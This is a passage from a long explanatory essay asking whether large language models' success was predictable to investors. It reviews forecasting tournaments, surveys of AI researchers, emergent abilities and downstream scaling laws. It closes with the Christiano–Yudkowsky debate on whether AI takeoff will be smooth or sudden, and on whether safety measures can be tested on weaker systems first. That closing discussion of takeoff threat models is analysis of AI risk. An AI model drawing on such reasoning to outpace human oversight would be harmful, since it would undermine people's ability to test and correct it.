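| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the results, but the results on MATH and MMLU were both above those ranges. Steinhardt had thought the forecasters too optimistic because they expected a score above 50% on MATH by 2025, but it took less than one year to reach that score.

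The prizes were small, about $20 per forecaster for each question, so perhaps people didn't try very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3% by then. After the results came out, one reader wrote that a score of 80% within the year should have had more than a 5% chance, but conceded that this was easy to say afterwards.

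However, the miss on MATH is poor evidence that forecasters underestimated scaling. The 50.3% came from Minerva, which Google made by training PaLM further on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning many times for each problem and gave the most common answer. PaLM on its own, at the same size, scored 8.8%, so 12.7% would have been a close forecast of what larger models alone could do. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had already said that accuracy rose so slowly with size that progress would need better methods. Google announced Minerva on the day the question closed, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

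The MMLU result has a similar explanation. It came from Chinchilla, while Gopher, trained with about the same compute but less text, scored 60.0%. The forecasters were almost right about what that much compute would achieve with the older training method. Using these misses as evidence that people underrated scale therefore requires separating the effect of size from the effect of method, though an investor cares only that models improved.

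In July 2022, Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for the following year. The June 2023 result on MATH, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU, 86.4%, was at the 66th. Two good forecasts by one person aren't much evidence, but they suggest that people can adjust quickly after seeing how wrong they were.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger exercise ran from June to October 2022, ending just before ChatGPT. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 participants included experts on particular risks, such as AI and nuclear war, and superforecasters, who had done well in earlier forecasting competitions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, including four about tests of AI. The probabilities below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters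 get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, are the ones each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

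On the Olympiad question, a forecaster who gave 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. The experts did better on all four questions, but still badly. These four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was bound to do badly on every question.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better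 than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

### What AI researchers predicted

The longest series of dated forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. Its first survey, in 2016, came before both GPT-3 and the Transformer. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when there would be an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

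| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Nobody can score these dates yet, and they aren't very consistent with each other. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the date for every occupation is always at least 69 years later. The changes between surveys are more informative. Between 2016 and the summer of 2022, researchers saw GPT-2, GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM, and the date for every task moved by one year. In the next year or so, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, it moved by 13 years. The respondents differed from survey to survey, but these changes suggest that the field didn't foresee the success of language models long in advance.

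The 2016 survey also asked about narrower milestones, some of which have since passed. Only a few dozen researchers answered each question.

| Milestone | Median date for an even chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by then |
| Write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | 2021, with OpenAI's Codex |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Arguably 2023, with GPT-4 |
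| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025, when a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems |

The researchers' forecasts were a few years too late for writing and coding, 25 years too late for mathematics, and too early for laundry. An investor who relied on them in 2016 would have expected usable AI writing within a decade, so the survey somewhat supports the view that commercially useful language models were foreseeable. It doesn't cover whether making an existing model larger would produce them.

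### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Driverless cars are the best-known example of AI arriving late. In August 2016 Ford promised fully driverless cars in a commercial ride service by 2021. A month later Lyft co-founder John Zimmer wrote that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Elon Musk announced in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of this happened on time, and Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022. Executives have reasons to sound confident in public, so these promises are weaker evidence of what people believed than anonymous survey answers.

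Forecasters with no product to sell may also have overestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, which analyses them, cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Within a year, Steinhardt's contest showed that forecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred.

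People may overestimate AI that has to act in the physical world or resist attack, and underestimate AI that works with text and mathematics. The forecasts about laundry, cars and altered images fit this pattern. But the pattern comes from looking at the results, so someone would have to write it down and test it on new questions before an investor could rely on it.

### A panel that did well

The most recent large forecasting panel with results is AI Digest's survey of 421 people, who predicted in early 2025 where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes.

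| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
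| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts of test scores are much better than those of 2021 and 2022, but they don't prove that people have learned to forecast AI. The respondents came mainly from the AI Digest's newsletter and followers on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the panel was far more bullish than the earlier ones and may have done well because AI progressed quickly that year. Those with the shortest timelines were no more accurate than the rest.

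Their largest error was about revenue. The survey's starting figure was an outdated $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. The more optimistic respondents expected revenue to triple, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct figure. It grew about 4.8-fold. An investor in 2018 had a much harder task than these respondents, who were unusually optimistic about AI and had to look only one year ahead, at companies that already had products on sale, yet still underestimated revenue by almost half.

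### Predicting the result of an experiment

Forecasts about the whole field involve many causes at once, so a more direct test of whether researchers can foresee results is to describe two ideas and ask which will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used this test with ideas from conference papers. Each pair came from a single paper that had compared both ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that won on more of them counted as better.

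Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs about language models. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. They also hardly agreed with each other. An expert's answer matched the group's majority 75.1% of the time, but that majority includes the expert's own vote, and five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% when Wen and colleagues picked out the best-performing expert on each topic. But they picked these experts by their scores on the same 45 pairs, with the same hindsight a historian might use to pick out Sutskever as the person to have listened to in 2017.

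Language models did no better at first. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, even with a tool that found and summarised earlier papers. After further training on 6,000 older pairs with known results, it was right on 77% of a full test set of 1,585 pairs. On the 45 pairs that the experts had judged, it got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts got 22, a difference that could be due to chance. The trained system was also right 63.6% of the time on a small set of unpublished ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

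So published results contain patterns that help predict new ones, and experienced researchers may not be using them. This somewhat supports the idea that the evidence available in 2018 could have justified more confidence in scaling than most people had. But choosing between two methods at a similar scale is far easier than deciding whether to spend a hundred times more on one of them.

### Judging a proposal

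Investors usually have to choose between plans rather than finished experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose between AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Afterward, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments that a researcher still felt strongly confident about.

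The final test keeps 92 pairs in which one such researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models could not search the web, so both may have judged less well than they could.

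This test scores answers against what a researcher preferred, whereas the experiment by Wen and colleagues scores them against actual results. If a panel in 2018 had compared a plan to train a very large language model with a plan to develop capsule networks, and had firmly preferred the capsules, a model that made the same choice would get full marks even though it had failed to predict the result. Preferences also include things that no experiment can settle. When Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions, they traced 21% of disagreements to how researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility. They traced 23% to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and of these two kinds of disagreement, only the second involves predictions that could turn out right or wrong.

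### Asking a model that has read nothing later

Anyone judging today whether GPT-3's success was predictable already knows that it succeeded. One way to avoid this hindsight would be to train a capable language model only on text written before, say, the end of 2018, and ask it for the probability that much larger language models would become valuable. Nobody appears to have published such a test about scaling, although models with early training cutoffs exist. In 2025 Songrun He and colleagues trained a series of fairly small ones with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, so that finance researchers could test stock-market predictions using models whose training text didn't include the outcomes.

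Telling a current model to answer as if it were 2018 is not a substitute for a forecast written down before the results. The model is in the same position as Fischhoff's students, who had to answer as if they had never heard how the war ended.

Even with a real cutoff, the training data can contain later knowledge. Web pages keep their original dates when people edit them, as Gwern has done with *The Scaling Hypothesis*, and a copy of a 2018 article may carry comments or links from 2023. Developers usually also train a model to answer questions, using examples that people or newer models wrote recently. If the model can search for documents, the search has to exclude those from after the cutoff. Wen and colleagues let their system retrieve only papers from before June 2024 and tested it on pairs of ideas in which at least one was newer.

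The question itself can also give away the answer. Hardly anyone in 2018 would have thought to ask whether a language model with 175 billion parameters would write working computer code, so merely asking might lead a model to answer yes. To prevent this, researchers could ask the same kind of question about every research programme that was prominent in 2018, including self-play, capsule networks and driverless cars. They would also have to decide on the wording beforehand, since anyone who tries twenty versions can choose the most impressive reply.

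A low probability from such a model would not prove that scaling was unforeseeable, because the model might be bad at forecasting. GPT-4.1 predicted research results little better than chance until it was trained on thousands of examples. If events in the other questions to which the model gave a 20% chance had happened about 20% of the time, its probability for language models would be worth taking seriously.

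## 2022 to 2026: whether lower loss predicts useful abilities

In November 2021 a participant in an online discussion posted a graph of falling language-model loss and argued that GPT-3 had been only a year or two ahead of the trend, so a competent observer in 2018 could roughly have expected it. Gwern answered with an imaginary interview with the owner of such a graph. The owner can extend the line and work out how much GPU time the next drop in loss will take, but has no idea at what size few-shot learning appears, which ability will follow writing code, or how low the loss must go to support a multi-billion-dollar company.

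The participant could not name anyone who had predicted few-shot learning in 2018, but replied that this was a far more specific question than whether some model would reach GPT-3's measured level. The participant also pointed to Google's chatbot Meena, whose responses people had rated more highly as its loss fell. Both points are fair, but an investor has to answer the specific question, because customers pay for what a model can do and not for its loss. Researchers have studied this question since 2022 by looking for downstream scaling laws, formulas that predict scores on useful tasks from compute, loss or the results of smaller models.

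### Predictable loss and unpredictable tasks

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, drew the same contrast as Gwern and supported it with measurements. Anthropic was building large models itself. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%. The full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. When Google enlarged a program-writing model from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that worked rose from 6% to 13%, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

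Loss can fall smoothly while abilities jump because loss is an average over a large amount of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose answers to sums make up one token in 100,000. If the loss on those tokens falls from 0.69 to 0.11, the model's chance of getting each one right rises from 50% to 90%, but this lowers the average loss over all the text by only 0.000006, which is too little to see on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where the temperature on a given day is much harder to predict than the average for the season.

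"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) concluded that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models, because a lower loss tends to go with better average scores across many tasks. That is reassuring for a company that can sell whatever its model turns out to be good at, but much less so for one that needs a particular ability, such as reliable translation, before it can sell anything.

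### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called the jumps "emergent abilities". They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples from earlier papers. The table's last column compares GPT-3's training compute with the training compute at which each ability appeared.

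| Ability | Model in which it appeared | Parameters | Compute, with GPT-3 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | A smaller GPT-3 | 13 billion | 0.07 |
| Solving maths problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 0.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1 |
| Questions designed to invite false answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 1.6 |
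| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 8 |

The last example shows how a failed test can mislead a model's own developers. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3 failed because it processes text in only one direction, and they suggested training an equally large model that works in both. PaLM later passed the test with the same one-directional design and about eight times the compute.

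Some training methods also appeared to work only in large models. One group at Google trained models further on tasks phrased as instructions, a method close to the one that later made ChatGPT useful. This hurt performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but helped at 68 billion. A laboratory that tried the method only on small models would have dropped it. But another group soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design, so the threshold depended partly on how the models were designed and trained. Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, and that better data can lower it.

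They also checked the loss on the correct answers for six of the tasks and found that it was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. They took this as a sign that scores can hide progress, but said it did not explain the jumps or let anyone predict where the next would come.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If the model has the same chance *p* of getting each token right, and *L* = −ln *p* is its loss on those tokens, then:

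$$\text{chance that the whole answer is right} = p^{10} = e^{-10L}$$

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per answer token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

The loss falls steadily from the first row to the last, while the score stays close to zero for three rows and then rises sharply. Small tests make the jump look more sudden. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will get nothing right on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so the researcher records a zero and concludes that the ability is absent.

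Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this explanation on models from the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a fully correct answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. Even the smallest models did better than chance when the researchers still required a fully correct answer but asked many more questions. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had listed from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave full marks or none on each multiple-choice question.

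Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) raise several objections in their survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Counting wrong tokens is a strange way to mark arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 may have only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Some improvements that look smooth are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to nearly 100% takes up little space. Performance on a few tasks in the 2022 collection, including one on the periodic table, had jumped even under scoring that gave partial credit.

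An investor also would not have known *L* in the example, because it is the loss on the answers to one task, while a scaling law predicts the average loss on all text. That average fell by about 25% from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If the loss on ten-token answers had fallen by the same proportion from 0.69, the score would have risen from 0.1% to only about 0.5%. Real arithmetic scores rose much more, so the loss on sums must have fallen much faster than the average, and the average curve doesn't show in advance which tasks will do this.

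A developer with a series of its own models can sometimes get around the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (March 2023), before the model finished training, the company recorded predictions of how often it would solve short programming exercises. It based these predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. To get a smooth trend, OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the success rate and left out the 15 hardest exercises. Most of the predictions came close.

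The same report gives an example where extending the trend would have led to a wrong prediction. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, the model is given a gamble and its result, and must answer whether taking the gamble was the right decision given the odds. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, apparently because they based their answers on the result. GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

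### Loss thresholds and lucky runs

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some jumps remained even under smooth measures, so scoring is not the whole explanation. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, keeping the training text, tokenization and architecture the same, and tested them on 12 tasks in English and Chinese.

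Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and however much text they had read. On eight of the tasks, including reading comprehension and trivia, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems), every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions by the probability the model gave to the right answer, which is a smooth measure, and the threshold remained.

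Their 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters, all stayed close to chance on those four tasks, even though some were trained on more text than GPT-3. A company that had run this as a pilot would have seen plenty of progress in reading comprehension but none in maths, so its decision might have depended on which tests it happened to choose.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest that both sides are partly right. Researchers normally train one model of each size. Zhao and her colleagues trained hundreds of small models on tasks such as adding long numbers, changing only the random starting point among models of the same size. At many sizes, some models had learned the task and others had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher with one model per size would see a sudden jump where one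 model happened to fail and the next larger one happened to succeed.

They found the same split when they wiped part of a small existing language model, retrained it 80 times and tested it on MMLU. The split persisted when they measured loss instead of correct answers. The models in the lower group mostly failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. Some of the famous jump on MMLU may therefore have come from models learning to reply with a letter, which is much less useful to a customer than learning law or medicine.

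Nobody can afford to train GPT-3 eighty times to check whether large models behave like this. If they do, what an investor gets by paying for a single large run depends partly on chance, and even a correct forecast would have to be a probability.

### Predictions from other people's models

By 2024 so many language models were available to download that researchers no longer had to train their own series to study scaling. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight standard tests. A single number per model, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the families differed in how much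 ability they got for the same compute.

The team then used these numbers in place of compute to predict performance on harder tasks. They fitted S-shaped curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. On four of the tasks that Wei and his colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, the curves predicted performance much better than compute did. The team also predicted GPT-4's score on tests of how well it acts as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They published their formulas in May 2024, and that September they found that the predictions were still accurate for 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

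Plotting so many models filled in most of the gaps in the old graphs. With only five models spread over several orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth curve can look like a sudden jump. The method still needs some models that have begun to succeed, even if only slightly, to predict the rest of the curve. It is little help for a task on which every existing model scores zero.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

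In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how predictability is lost on multiple-choice tests, which should be easy to predict because the model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than the other options. They used five model families and twelve tests.

The researchers first measured the probability a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a typical science test, this probability rose closely with compute for about 90% of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). When they compared the correct answer only with the listed alternatives, as the test does, the share of questions meeting that standard fell to 40%. It fell again when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

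The score is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The larger model has learned something about the subject but now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to predict how the probability of every wrong answer will change, and a loss curve gives almost no information about those changes. Using a smoother score did not help here, because it still depended on the wrong answers. This weakens the 2023 paper's claim that better scoring makes abilities predictable. Schaeffer was the first author of both papers.

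### How often the laws hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how scores on 46 downstream tasks changed as loss fell. The tasks came from an earlier study whose title stated that language models scale reliably on such tasks. Scores followed a smooth, predictable trend on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores jumped, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no pattern.

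Small choices in experimental setup also changed the results. On one question-answering test, the better of two training datasets became the worse one when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web pages. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another, which had formatted the questions differently. The count comes from existing experiments, so it reflects current practice more than what is possible.

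Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) are more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they predicted test scores directly from the training budget, without first predicting loss. A simple power law for the logarithm of accuracy worked well on several popular tests for models with up to 17 billion parameters, provided the ratio of text to parameters stayed the same. They found that the usual method, which predicts loss from compute and then scores from loss, accumulates errors from both steps.

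Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies held constant. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of such methods, loss matches ability closely as long as the training text stays the same, even if size and design change. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families, trained on different text in different ways. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web pages gave a correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking on hard tests of maths, science and programming, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers instead measured how well each model anticipated the steps of a worked solution, the correlation rose to 0.81. Loss curves are therefore a decent guide when one laboratory scales up one recipe, but they are of little help to an investor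 comparing laboratories.

The most impressive forecasts so far come from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026), which deals with the case that had defeated earlier methods, where all the small models score near zero. The researchers make the test easier in steps, for example by showing a model the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first two tenths, and so on. Small models that fail the real test succeed with enough help, and a larger model needs less help to reach the same score. The researchers fit one formula relating score to both model size and amount of help, then set the help to zero to predict scores on the real test.

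A forecast using hints predicted a model's score on a set of school maths problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three maths and general-knowledge tests, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

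### What a laboratory in 2018 could have used

The small models in the hinted method used about as much compute as GPT-1, whose training cost a few thousand dollars. In principle, a laboratory in 2018 could have trained such a series and written out some solutions by hand. But the 3-point forecast relied on hints from a second, stronger model that came out in 2024. Other versions need only written solutions, but in 2018 nobody had thought of them or shown that they work, so they would have been a weak reason to spend $500 million.

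Ruan and colleagues' approach could not have been used at the end of 2018. It needs dozens of models from different developers, and only a handful worth including existed then. Seven of the eight tests they used to measure general ability didn't exist yet. Their cutoff for a "weaker" model was about a thousand times GPT-1's compute. A single training run of that size was affordable, at roughly $1.7 million on rented V100 chips used at a third of their top speed, but nobody could have known that the tasks would become predictable at that scale.

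A researcher in 2018 could easily have recorded the probability a model gave to each correct answer. But the measures that showed gradual improvement in 2023 aren't evidence that anyone in 2018 knew which measure to track. Schaeffer and his colleagues chose theirs after seeing which tasks had sudden jumps in scores. Choosing a measure this way is a form of hindsight bias, because with dozens available, somebody can usually find one that makes a known result look gradual.

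Even with the right measure, forecasts would have ranged widely. In the ten-token example, suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the loss on the answers. Getting from a score of 0.1% to 35% then takes about 8.5 tenfold increases. If each removes 25%, it takes about 6.6. Those two rates would be hard to tell apart with three small models, but the compute required differs by a factor of about 80.

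A laboratory in 2018 could still have run a cheap pilot, training models of several sizes on the same text so that loss was as informative as possible, and testing them on many tasks. If its models had behaved like those of Du and colleagues, steady progress on the easier tasks would have been a good reason to pay for a larger set of models. It would not have shown that language models would one day write software or solve competition maths.

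### From test scores to paying customers

Forecasting a model's test scores is still different from forecasting its revenue. Ganguli and colleagues made an early attempt to connect the two by testing whether models could recommend products without special training, a task with obvious commercial value. Larger models made better recommendations, but the experiment didn't show that any shop would replace its existing software, which an investor would need to know.

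All-or-nothing scoring matters here too, because customers often use it. A business that asks a model to carry out a 20-step task gets little value if only 19 steps are correct. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly 36% of the time, and someone has to check everything. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and the business may be able to check only a sample. The improvement per step is small and smooth, so a scientist who wants to know what changed inside the model can reasonably call the jump in completed tasks a mirage. But that jump may greatly change what the customer will pay.

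The gap between lower loss and useful abilities became a subject of public argument in late 2024. The argument was about pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In November The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had by then left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Altman replied on X that "there is no wall". The companies had stopped publishing their loss curves, so outsiders couldn't tell whether loss had departed from its earlier trend or had kept falling without producing much improvement that people noticed.

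OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model yet. In the company's own tests, people preferred its answers to those of the older GPT-4o 57% of the time for everyday questions and 63% for professional ones. Developers paid 30 times as much to send text to GPT-4.5 as to send it to GPT-4o. Karpathy, who thought GPT-4.5 had used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, described it as a little better at everything in ways that were hard to point to. He posted five pairs of answers on X without saying which model wrote which, and in four of the five most voters preferred the older model. The poll was informal, but it gives a fair picture of what a customer might notice. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July and recommended a cheaper model.

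Meanwhile, another use of compute was producing obvious gains. In September 2024 OpenAI had introduced o1, which it trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 12%. GPT-4.5 solved 37% despite its size, while o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, solved 87%.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found the same division across about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed after further training. On four of six tests, mostly of knowledge and general reasoning, this ceiling barely changed between model generations, so compute predicted it well. On hard maths problems it kept rising, because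 developers were getting more out of the same pretraining. Before further training, models were already close to the ceiling on knowledge tests but far below it on maths and following instructions.

The people who said in 2024 that pretraining was bringing less visible gains therefore had a point, at least about GPT-4.5. Models have improved quickly since then, so those who concluded that AI progress was ending were wrong. Pretraining has also kept contributing. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of its leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training, and saw "no walls in sight".

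With GPT-4.5, OpenAI was in much the same position as the owner of Gwern's graph. The company had years of private measurements, a hundred million users to learn from and a record of predicting loss accurately, yet it spent heavily on a model that it withdrew from developers after less than five months. An investor in 2018 would have had to make the same kind of guess without any of those advantages.

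## 2021 to 2026: whether AI was underfunded, and what that says about sudden progress

Whether investors missed an obvious opportunity before GPT-3 also matters to a debate among researchers about whether AI will keep improving smoothly or in sudden jumps. Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that if progress is smooth, governments and companies will see very powerful AI coming and can test safety measures on slightly weaker systems, but if it jumps, those measures must be ready before anyone can try them out.

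### Why competition should make progress smooth

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, is the best-known defender of the smooth view. In a 2018 essay, he predicted that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, would double over a four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

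His main argument is that if investors compete for every gain they can see, no large, cheap gain should go unused for long, and each advance should follow a slightly smaller one that already makes money. Suppose a company is about to spend $1 billion on an AI system that will transform the economy. Six months earlier, a rival could have spent $500 million on a slightly worse system and earned huge profits until the better one arrived. The same reasoning applies to an even weaker system six months before that.

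Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer who described the drawbridge experiment in 2007, expects sudden jumps in AI progress. One of his main examples is human evolution, since chimpanzees have brains very similar to ours but only humans built nuclear reactors. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to invent technology, so a large improvement could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap, but only because its managers had overlooked something obvious for years. Christiano doesn't expect AI companies to neglect profit in this way.

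GPT-3 is an awkward case for this argument. OpenAI got new abilities mostly by enlarging GPT-2, and Google could easily have paid for the same training run. If other companies could have made the same gain, the AI industry was much like the company without a sales department.

### What the two sides said in 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in an online chat in September 2021, and again in written comments that November. Yudkowsky thought people who reasoned like Christiano had been surprised by GPT-3 and by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He accepted that a slightly weaker system usually comes before a powerful one, but said the weaker system might not be impressive enough to persuade a board to spend $100 million on scaling. He also doubted that investors are so alert. Even stock markets, where anyone can trade, reacted late to Covid,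 and far fewer people can fund a large AI model.

Christiano answered that GPT-3 was much closer to what he expected than to what Yudkowsky's view implied. He called it "really dumb" and pointed out that OpenAI had spent about a hundred times more on it than on GPT-2. He preferred to measure progress by what a system is worth to customers, and by that measure GPT-3 was not a jump, since two years later OpenAI still expected less than $30 million in annual revenue. He did count "ML labs failing to make investments in scaling" as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but he saw more evidence against it.

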